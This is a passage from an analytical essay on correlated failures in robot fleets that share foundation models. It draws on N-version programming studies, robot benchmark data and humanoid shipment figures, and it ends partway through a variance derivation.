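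Newer models do better on safety, partly because developers train them for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a robot reasoning model based on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, and refers readers to that model's documentation for known limitations. The two models comply about equally well with Google's rules on harmful content, but the robot version has become much better at following safety instructions and monitoring people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Further training thus improved some safety skills but left other behaviour much the same.

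Training against known hazards could make robots more alike. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides 40,000 training examples and a benchmark of 1,632 tests. If many makers used these examples, their robots would probably all improve on the same hazards and could all remain weak on any that the examples left out. This is still likely to be better than each maker starting with nothing.

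Tests also need to cover what robots do, because an agent can recognise a hazard and still plan a dangerous action, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes. *HazardArena* (2026) uses tasks labelled safe or unsafe to test policies that control a robot's movements. It cautions that when a robot doesn't complete an unsafe task, it may have refused or may have tried and failed.

In the simulated test by Zhu and colleagues, five robots with different bodies ran one checkpoint and failed the same three tasks, but success rates couldn't show whether they had misread the scene. A better test would show two different robots the same confusing objects and record which object each reaches for first. Fang and colleagues already record whether a gripper touches the right object, even if the robot then drops it. The new test would need to apply a similar measure to one checkpoint in several bodies.

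### Semantic, perceptual and control errors

The sceptic can reply that answering exam questions has little to do with interacting with the physical world. Two models that give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question might still drop different cups when each controls a gripper. This objection is stronger for some types of error than for others.

| Type of error | Example | Can it follow the model? | What a different body can change |
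|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Treating drain cleaner as water | Yes, unless fine-tuning corrects it | Usually little |
| Perceptual | Misjudging where the jug's handle is | Often, if the robots have the same image encoder | Camera angle, depth sensing and touch |
| Control | Letting the jug slip | Only partly, through learned movements | Joints, grip, motors and wear |

The argument that hardware differences keep failures independent is strongest for control errors. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied VLAs controlling robots with worn or damaged joints. Success fell by different amounts depending on which joint had the fault. Wear differs from robot to robot, so these failures would often be independent even in a fleet with one policy, and no exam would predict them. *What Breaks Embodied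 AI Security* (2026) adds that a sensible plan can still be physically unsafe, and that the same action can have different consequences under different physical conditions.

Whether a perceptual error follows a model to another robot depends on the model as well as the camera. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) analysed failures of thirteen general-purpose models that controlled robots. Many had trouble marking the same physical point in two camera views. This error could follow a model to any robot with two cameras, but stronger models tended to make it less often, and the software that calculates the point's position rejected marks that didn't match. This check would not catch the drain cleaner mistake, because a model can mark the same point on the wrong jug in both views.

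Some errors were common to a whole generation of models. Earlier Qwen models made mistakes in 47.3 to 81.8% of the calculations they ran, by reversing conversions between coordinate systems or mixing up ways of writing rotations. Switching to newer Qwen and GPT models largely corrected these errors, but changing the robot's arm would not have.

The argument that differences in hardware and environment keep failures independent is weakest for semantic errors. Deciding whether a liquid is safe to drink is much like answering an exam question, and the robot may need no unusual movement to act on a wrong answer. The matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found are therefore relevant, though they came from text alone. Deliberately designed inputs that fool several robots are a separate problem.

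Some semantic errors do depend on the body, because a choice that works on one robot can fail on another. Suppose a model estimates that a 15-kilogram box weighs 8 kilograms and has two robots lift it with one arm. A robot that can lift 10 kilograms per arm may drop the box, while one that can lift 20 will carry it without trouble, even though the model made the same mistake in both.

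## Why do systems built differently still fail on the same problems?

Some problems are hard for almost anyone, so separately built systems tend to fail on the same ones even if they have no parts in common. Using different methods weakens this tendency. If each method works well on the problems where the other does poorly, two systems can fail together less often than independent ones would, but a small number of problems that are hard for both is enough to cancel this benefit. Most of the evidence comes from software, where researchers can give every program the same inputs. Robots in a fleet encounter different scenes, so only some of these results apply to them.

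### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. The method should improve reliability most if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

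Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

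Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. They rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

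Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

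But programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing may catch individual slips but miss misconceptions that many people share. If testing has this effect on robots too, the failures that remain after each maker's own tests will be more alike than the ones the makers fixed. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others.

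### Why varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the builders. Let θ(x) be the chance that a system fails on problem x, if we pick the system at random from all those that builders might produce. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Pick two systems separately. On any particular problem x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
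2. Average this over all the problems that the systems will encounter. The chance that both fail is E[θ²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what we would get if failures were independent. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every problem is equally hard, so systems built independently fail independently only in that case.

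Suppose that 99% of scenes are so easy that no robot fails, and that half of all robots fail in the remaining 1%. Compare this with a world in which every scene is equally hard:

| | One robot fails | Both fail | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scene has θ = 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0 |
| 99% of scenes have θ = 0, 1% have θ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5 |

Testing robots one at a time would give the same failure rate in both worlds, but robots fail together 100 times as often in the second.

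Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much this reduces the value of voting. In their example, each program fails twice in 10,000 runs on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, a vote would need 17 programs to be that reliable. And if more than half of all programs fail on some problem, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on that problem.

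The formula describes the average pair, and a particular pair may fail together much less often. Many pairs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed on the same input. Someone choosing a backup for a particular robot should test that pair rather than rely on the average.

### A small arm and a large arm

The model so far treats both systems as products of the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to two different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

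P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same problems. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and the two then fail together less often than independent systems would. Negative covariance is the sceptic's best mathematical argument, because different robot bodies could plausibly have opposite weaknesses.

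Suppose a small arm struggles with heavy loads and a large arm struggles to reach into cramped shelves:

| Scenes | Share of all scenes | Small arm fails | Large arm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Cramped shelf | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| All others | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Each arm fails in 5% of scenes, but the two never fail in the same scene. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of scenes.

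Now suppose both arms share a model that misreads one scene in 100, all from the "all others" row, and that both arms always fail in those scenes. Each arm now fails in 6% of scenes. Both fail in 1%, almost three times the 0.36% expected if their failures were independent. The misread scenes account for a sixth of each arm's failures and all of the joint failures. The covariance stays negative only if the model misreads fewer than about one scene in 360.

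Robot arms can fail on the same problems without sharing a model. If two unrelated models both have trouble seeing clear glass, the arms will still tend to fail on the same glass objects. A shared model adds its own errors to the difficulties the arms would have had in common anyway.

Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the covariance cannot be negative if both failure rates rise with the same underlying difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also considers a negative covariance less likely, though it adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. Mixing methods can still help, because θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². So on average, a mixed pair fails together no more often than a pair chosen by tossing a coin between two As and two Bs. But it can fail together more often than two As if B is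 a much poorer method.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million inputs.

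Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, although none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the initial test ever failed.

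Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387.44 inputs, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 130.99 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Of these groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The fall in the average overstates how much voting improves on a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and in any group of three that included it, the other two could usually outvote it. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it can't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it.

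Majority voting among programs helps more when different models write them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all three programs, the figure fell to 27%. Changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect.

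The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a bad sign for robots, since a backup would be most useful in rare and extreme scenes. But stronger models had more distinctive failures in this test, unlike the models in Kim and colleagues' study of wrong answers to exam questions. The twelve models did not include the leading ones of late 2026, so it is hard to know which pattern those would follow.

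### Why pairs can mislead

Even if every pair of systems looks safe, the whole group may still fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of scene and two fleets of three robots, A, B and C:

| Kind of scene | Who fails in the first fleet | Who fails in the second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | Only A | A and B |
| 3 | Only B | A and C |
| 4 | Only C | B and C |

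In both fleets, each robot fails in half of the scenes and any two fail together in a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But all three fail together in a quarter of the scenes in the first fleet and never in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for failures shared by all of 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

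Chen's explanation is that a few problems defeat every model. If this happens on a share π of problems, and each of m models otherwise fails independently with probability a, then

P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

Suppose all models fail on the same 1% of problems (π) and each fails independently on 5% of the rest (a). Two models then fail together on 1.25% of problems and three on 1.01%. Adding more models can't bring the figure below 1%. Predictions from pairwise correlations keep falling as the group grows, so they become too optimistic. In Chen's data, the observed rate of joint failure matched the prediction for two models. For all 67 models, it was about 2.5 times the rate given by a simpler version of the prediction.

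Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some of these failures may come from the grading. Chen used a program to match answers, and such a program can mark every model wrong if it rejects a correct answer because of how it is written. The best model scored only 83.6%, which seems low for a leading model on such problems. Chen found a similar pattern in programming tasks, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems, but that sample is even smaller.

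How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. At least one model correctly answered each multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10 (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often be right by luck. A robot choosing between two jugs might also be right by luck, but guessing helps much less when it has to work out how to clear a cluttered table.

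### When robots meet different scenes

These studies give every system the same input, but two household robots are rarely in the same situation at the same moment. If one robot encounters scene X while another encounters scene Y, Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Cov(θ(X), θ(Y)).

For robots in unconnected homes, the covariance is close to 0, so simultaneous failures are about as rare as the sceptic expects. The same mistakes can still appear on different days. If both robots face the same scene, the covariance equals the full variance. Two robots in one warehouse would fall between these cases, because bad lighting or a new type of package can make work harder for both.

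Small differences between scenes may also help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. They tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of these occurred only in a particular internal state that the two copies didn't reach at the same time. The review also describes an experiment with the 1986 programs, in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had caused failures and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, a slightly different camera position might prevent some perceptual errors but not others.

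Voting mostly doesn't help a fleet, because each robot acts alone. A maker that replaced half its robots with a different type that failed equally often would only reduce the number of robots that share any one fault.

The mathematics applies more directly when two systems on one robot process the same scene, such as a policy and a detector that should stop the robot before it hits someone. Ghanem proposes measuring how much their failures overlap with the same kind of ratio as *Picking on the Same Person*, observed joint failures divided by the number expected if the systems failed independently. In the earlier example, where the detector missed half the people the policy steered towards but only one person in 1,000 overall, the ratio would be 500.

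## How often do robot policies fail on the same scenes?

Robot policies fail on the same scenes more often than they would by chance, but far from always. Researchers ran four policies on 40 matching scenes at two sites with nearly identical arms. The correlation between a policy's failures at one site and its failures at the other averaged about 0.43, compared with about 0.15 for different policies at different sites. A policy therefore seems to repeat some of its failures across sites, although chance also strongly affects whether a robot completes a given attempt. Nobody appears to have run this test with two models and two different robot bodies.

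### Ninety numbered scenes

The best data come from *VLA-REPLICA*, a robot test that any laboratory can build for about $1,050. It uses a small SO-101 arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box that keeps the lighting constant. Testers set up each of its 90 numbered scenes to match a reference photograph.

Fifty of the scenes resemble the training demonstrations. They cover ten tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, opening a toy oven and lifting a bowl a set number of times. The other 40 scenes differ from the demonstrations in some way, such as the colour of a towel or the number of times the robot has to press a button.

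Seven policies attempted every scene once, with 90 seconds for each attempt. They all learned from the same 500 demonstrations. Three (ACT and two versions of a design called DiT) were trained from scratch, and the other four (SmolVLA, X-VLA, π0 and its successor π0.5) were fine-tuned from pretrained VLAs. π0.5 did best, succeeding on 54% of the familiar scenes and 35% of the changed ones. The policies trained from scratch succeeded on 12 to 18% of the familiar scenes and 3 to 8% of the changed ones.

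Someone with no experience of the test then built a second copy at another location, where the researchers ran ACT, SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5 on 40 of the scenes. Average success fell only slightly, from 49% to 48% on familiar scenes and from 55% to 50% on changed ones. But 42 of the 160 individual outcomes were different, with 19 going from failure to success and 23 from success to failure.

### One policy at two sites

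*VLA-REPLICA* lists the outcome of every attempt but gives no correlations. The figures below are calculated from the outcomes for the 40 scenes that the policies attempted at both sites.

| Policy | Failures at first site | Failures at second site | Failed at both | Expected by chance | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 30 | 29 | 26 | 21.8 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | 21 | 21 | 16 | 11.0 | 0.50 |
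| π0 | 16 | 19 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| π0.5 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 3.6 | 0.41 |

With only 40 scenes, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.16, so the differences between the four policies may not mean much.

Some tasks are harder than others, which makes failures coincide, but this accounts for only about a third of the overlap beyond chance. Across the four policies, chance alone would give 44 joint failures. Allowing for how often each policy failed each task raises the expected number to 49, and the actual number was 59. The remaining excess seems to depend on the particular scene.

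In the whiteboard task, for example, π0.5 erased the board at both sites in the two scenes without distracting objects and failed in the three scenes with them. ACT succeeded only in the third scene, again at both sites. Each policy therefore had its own pattern of failure, which stayed the same on a different arm.

Small differences between the two arms could explain the failures that did not recur, but results also vary between attempts on a single robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested checkpoints twice on the same ten object placements. The second attempt succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where the first had succeeded and in 23 of the 44 where it had failed, a correlation of only about 0.18. The correlation may be lower than in *VLA-REPLICA* because ten placements probably differ less from each other than 40 scenes from five tasks.

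Much of this variation probably arises outside the model. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) replayed the same recorded start to a two-armed robot's policy. On a computer, the policy reproduced its saved actions exactly, but the physical robot did not consistently move in the same direction. If a finger touches an object a millimetre further left, the next camera image changes, and so does the next movement.

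This supports the sceptic, because it means that even identical robots in matching scenes will often not fail together. But the fault remains. π0.5 failed at the second site in 7 of the 11 scenes it had failed at the first, compared with 6 of the 29 in which it had succeeded. A robot that fails a certain kind of scene two times in three will still fail often if it encounters many scenes of that kind.

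### Two policies in the same scene

The same 40 scenes allow a comparison between policies. These correlations are also calculated from the published outcomes.

| Policies | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| SmolVLA and ACT | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| SmolVLA and π0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| SmolVLA and π0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| ACT and π0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| ACT and π0.5 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
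| Average | 0.23 | 0.13 |

These results give little evidence that related models share more failures. π0 and π0.5 seem to fail together at the first site because they are related, but at the second site their failures are no more correlated than those of SmolVLA and ACT.

The correlation for one policy at two sites averaged 0.43. Comparing this with different policies at two sites is slightly fairer than comparing it with different policies at one site, because the site then changes in both cases. Pairing each policy at the first site with the three other policies at the second gives 12 correlations, which average 0.15, close to the average of 0.18 for different policies at the same site. Changing the policy therefore made much more difference than changing the site.

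With so few scenes, the difference could still be luck. One way to check is to compare all 24 ways of matching the four policies at the first site with the four at the second. The correct matching gives the highest average correlation. If nothing specific to each policy carried over between sites, the correct matching would come out highest about one time in 24.

The choice of scenes probably makes the policies look more independent than they are. For the second site, the researchers chose the tasks with the highest success rates, which left out many scenes that every policy had failed. Over all 90 scenes at the first site, the average correlation for the same six pairs is 0.31 instead of 0.23.

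### Failing together without a shared model

At the first site, all seven policies failed on 35 of the 90 scenes, although one of those scenes has no recorded outcome for one policy. If their failures were independent, all seven would be expected to fail on about 15 scenes. Seventeen of the 35 involved counting. No policy pressed the button the right number of times when that number had not appeared in the demonstrations.

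Three of these policies had been trained from scratch, so a shared foundation model can't explain all seven results. One possible cause is the demonstrations, which showed the button being pressed either once or three times. Another is a common design in which the policy chooses its movements from the current camera images. Such a policy can't distinguish the second press from the fourth, because the scene looks the same before both. The researchers saw policies lose count, for example by shaking a pepper pot again and again instead of putting it down. Buying a robot with a different foundation model wouldn't help if the new model also kept no record of what it had done.

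Policies can also fail in the same scene for different reasons. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations of each task and recorded how far each policy got. When a Franka arm had to close a laptop, G0.5 always began to lower the lid but failed to get it halfway down in 24 of 25 attempts. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. Both policies would count as failing in many of the same scenes, although G0.5 had trouble with the main movement and MolmoAct2 with the last few millimetres.

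The success rates in *RoboColosseum* also give a rough estimate of how correlated two models' failures are across tasks on the same robot. The estimate leaves out any correlation that comes from the exact position of the objects, and it uses only five tasks per robot. Averaged over the ten pairs of models, the correlation is 0.04 on the SO-101, 0.06 on the Franka and 0.22 on the two-armed YAM. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA 2.0 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. The correlation between these two models across the five tasks is about −0.35.

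So two policies can have opposite weaknesses even when they use the same arm and learned from the same demonstrations. This supports the idea that diversity helps, though here it came from the models rather than the hardware.

On the fourth robot, the G1 humanoid, all five models failed all 125 of their attempts. No correlation can be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero. The result still matters to anyone hoping to use one of these models as a backup for another, since none of them would have helped.

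### Why the larger tests don't settle it

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports many more paired trials than *VLA-REPLICA*. Testers at seven universities chose their own tasks and compared two policies without knowing which was which. For 612 of these comparisons, the testers then ran the other five policies on the same task, which gave 4,284 attempts in all. This is enough to measure joint failures quite precisely, but *RoboArena* uses the data to rank the policies.

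Each of the seven policies in RoboArena also came from one of two base models, PaliGemma or π0, and all ran on one type of robot. If they often failed together, there would be no unrelated policy to compare them with. The ranking method assumes that policies succeed or fail independently after accounting for task difficulty, so it could treat a flaw inherited by all seven as a property of the task.

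RoboColosseum is larger and more varied, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. Two models attempted each task one after the other on the same robot, and Nguyen and colleagues kept both results. But each scene was tested with only two models and one type of robot. No model's success rate exceeded 13% in any category of task, so even independent models would fail together on most tasks.

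Some large collections of robot attempts lack the information needed to match scenes across policies. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) contains 3,718 labelled attempts by seven policies at 12 tasks, all trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. According to *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes the test behind this collection, the operators varied the objects' positions but did not record them. The data therefore show how often each policy failed at a task, but not whether two policies failed on the same arrangement of objects.

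Indirect evidence also suggests that policies have different weaknesses. In *SWAP* (2026), a program that switched between two policies during a task succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the better policy alone. This doesn't measure how often both policies would have failed on the same scene, because switching can succeed where each policy alone would fail, for example if one is good at grasping a cup and the other at putting it down.

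*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) comes closest to comparing robot bodies. Laboratories in two countries used the same random numbers to set up matching scenes for two robots, a wheeled Stretch 3 and a four-legged Spot with an arm. Both robots had to open doors and drawers by at least 10 centimetres, and the researchers recorded every attempt. But the robots also had different software, so if they failed in different scenes, either the body or the software could be the reason.

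### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, researchers would need to run at least two models on at least two bodies, in the same scenes, and repeat every attempt. Ideally, one checkpoint of each model would control both bodies, so that separate fine-tuning could not account for the difference. The experiment would give four kinds of correlation:

| Attempts compared | What the correlation measures |
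|---|---|
| Same model, same body, run twice | How repeatable failures are |
| Same model, different bodies | What the model and the scene have in common |
| Different models, same body | What the body and the scene have in common |
| Different models, different bodies | Scenes that are hard for both |

If the second correlation is clearly higher than the fourth, robots with different bodies are more likely to fail on the same scenes when they share a model. If the third is higher than the fourth, sharing a body also makes failures on the same scenes more likely.

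The repeated attempts are important because chance lowers all the correlations. *VLA-REPLICA* ran each policy only once per scene at each site, so it can't separate chance from differences between the two arms. With repeats, it is possible to correct for chance:

corrected correlation = correlation between bodies / √(repeat correlation on body 1 × repeat correlation on body 2)

Suppose that repeated attempts correlate at 0.5 on each body, and that one model's failures on the two bodies correlate at 0.4. The corrected value is 0.8, so the two robots have trouble with mostly the same scenes, even though the uncorrected correlation looks moderate. If the failures of two different models on different bodies correlate at 0.1, the corrected value is only 0.2.

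The experiment would need many more scenes than *VLA-REPLICA*. With 40 scenes, the difference between two correlations is uncertain by about 0.22, nearly as large as the gap between 0.43 and 0.15. With 400 scenes, the uncertainty falls to about 0.07. Two models, two bodies and two attempts at each scene would then require 3,200 attempts. That is far more than the 10 to 60 trials to which tests in this field are often limited, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), but fewer than RoboArena's 4,284. At 90 seconds each, the attempts would take 80 hours of robot time, plus time to reset the scenes.

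The order of the attempts matters too. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of eight from identical starting positions after an unrelated change in the laboratory. If researchers tested one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change like this could look like a difference between the models. It would be better to alternate between the models without letting the tester know which one is running.

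Both bodies should be able to reach the objects and succeed in a fair share of the scenes, or the G1's problem would recur. At least some scenes should also require the robot to identify an object. A failed attempt in *VLA-REPLICA* may only mean that a block slipped or that the arm did not return to its starting position, so the testers should also record which object each robot reaches for first.

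Training a third model from scratch on the same demonstrations would help separate the effect of a shared foundation model from that of shared training data. So would a second set of demonstrations from different people, because competing robot makers would normally record their own. If one foundation model still failed in the same scenes after fine-tuning on both sets, and on both bodies, that would be strong evidence that different hardware is not enough to keep failures independent. If its failures were no more alike than those of unrelated models, the sceptic would be right about repeated failures as well as simultaneous ones, at least for the kinds of scene in the test.

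## Are robot fleets still too small for correlated failures to matter?

Robot fleets are probably already large enough for correlated failures to matter, although their size still limits how many robots a shared fault can affect and therefore the total harm. A failure correlation of 0.01 can dominate the pattern of failures in a fleet of a few hundred robots. Correlation is also hard to notice in small fleets, so a record without obvious correlated failures is weak evidence that robots fail independently.

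### Counting humanoids

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Counterpoint has since counted over 16,000 for the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

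Definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. For 2025, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000 shipments, while the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives sales of about 7,000. The federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for commercial work, excluding research and entertainment. Two of the most popular lines, Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series, are small, so the height limit excludes much of the market. The federation also totals figures from 238 suppliers without scaling them up to the whole industry.

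Some counts cover robots made, and others cover robots shipped. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts Chinese production in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 shipped by Chinese makers that year.

These numbers are tiny beside the stock of industrial robots, which reached 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Counterpoint counts about 54,000 humanoids shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026, about 1% of that stock. But the gap in yearly sales may close soon. The federation forecasts 806,000 new industrial robots in 2029, and IDC now expects more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030.

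### How many work unsupervised on one model?

A shipped robot matters to the argument about shared models only if it runs the same model as many others and acts without a person controlling it. No one appears to have published a count of such robots, either in total or for any one checkpoint. The best substitute is to look at what buyers use their robots for.

In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, data collection and research. Many of these robots repeat rehearsed movements or have a person steering them. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 8,000 robots across those three categories.

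Only some of those 8,000 robots work autonomously. The International Federation of Robotics finds that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold*, which presents research by the firm Interact Analysis, attributes current growth mainly to many small pilots and predicts that most near-term deployments will be semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or human operators handling some tasks. The robots also come from several makers, some of which develop their own models. A reasonable guess is that the largest group of humanoids working autonomously on one checkpoint has between a few hundred and a few thousand robots.

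That guess leaves out robots with other bodies. If one in 1,000 of the world's industrial robots ran on a foundation model, that would be 5,000 robots. But Rivière and Denain point out that the commercial tasks robots already do autonomously, such as warehouse picking, are simpler, and that purpose-built systems do them well. The owners of those robots therefore have less reason to switch to a foundation model.

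Makers could settle the question by publishing how many active robots run each checkpoint and how many hours they work without human help. Shipment figures are a poor guide because a robot in a storeroom counts as much as one that works all day.

### Are robots' bodies becoming more alike?

AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, which suggests that robot bodies are becoming less diverse as fleets grow, though the latest figures are less clear. The table gives Counterpoint's market shares, with those for 2025 taken from Robotics and Automation News (2026). The last column, calculated from these shares, gives the chance that two humanoids picked at random from that period's shipments come from the same maker.

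| Period | AgiBot | Unitree | Third-largest maker | Chance of the same maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | UBTech, 5% | About 18% |
| First half of 2026 | 43% | 31% | Galbot, 5% | About 29% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 29% | 26% | UBTech, 20% | About 20% |

The top two makers' combined share rose from 58% to 74% and then fell to 55%, largely because UBTech's deliveries jumped. The fall in one quarter may not be a trend, and the earlier rise depends on whose figures are used. Omdia, another research firm, already gave the two companies about 72% of shipments in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

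A company's fleet can grow even as its market share falls. AgiBot shipped about 5,000 humanoids in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and roughly 4,600 in the third quarter. Global Times reports that it had made a total of 20,000 by September. If they all had the same fault, the number of robots affected would depend on that total, not on AgiBot's market share.

Robots from different makers may also share parts. Between January and June 2026, Chinese companies shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and neighbouring companies could easily buy the same motor or sensor. But Robotics and Automation News reports that Unitree makes its own motors, gears and sensors, so not every maker buys these parts from a supplier.

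Robots with similar bodies can have different models. Unitree sells many of its G1 robots to researchers and teachers, who often run their own software, so there may be hundreds of different policies in use on the G1. A weak wrist joint could affect every G1, but a semantic error in one laboratory's policy would not. AgiBot has three lines of robots with different bodies and is developing its own foundation model, GO-3. If it used GO-3 in all three lines, the same semantic error could appear in robots with different bodies.

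The least diverse fleets are large groups of one maker's robots doing the same work in the same place. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots have been working at a theme park in Hengqin since September, and another 100 guide shoppers in ASDA stores. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops. A crowd, a power cut or a holiday costume could make many of these robots fail at once.

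### What a small correlation does to a large fleet

Correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but makes the number vary more from day to day. Let N be the number of robots, p the probability that a robot fails on a given day, and ρ the failure correlation between any two robots. Give each robot a score of 1 if it fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the total then follows in three steps:

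1. The variance of one robot's score is p(1 − p).
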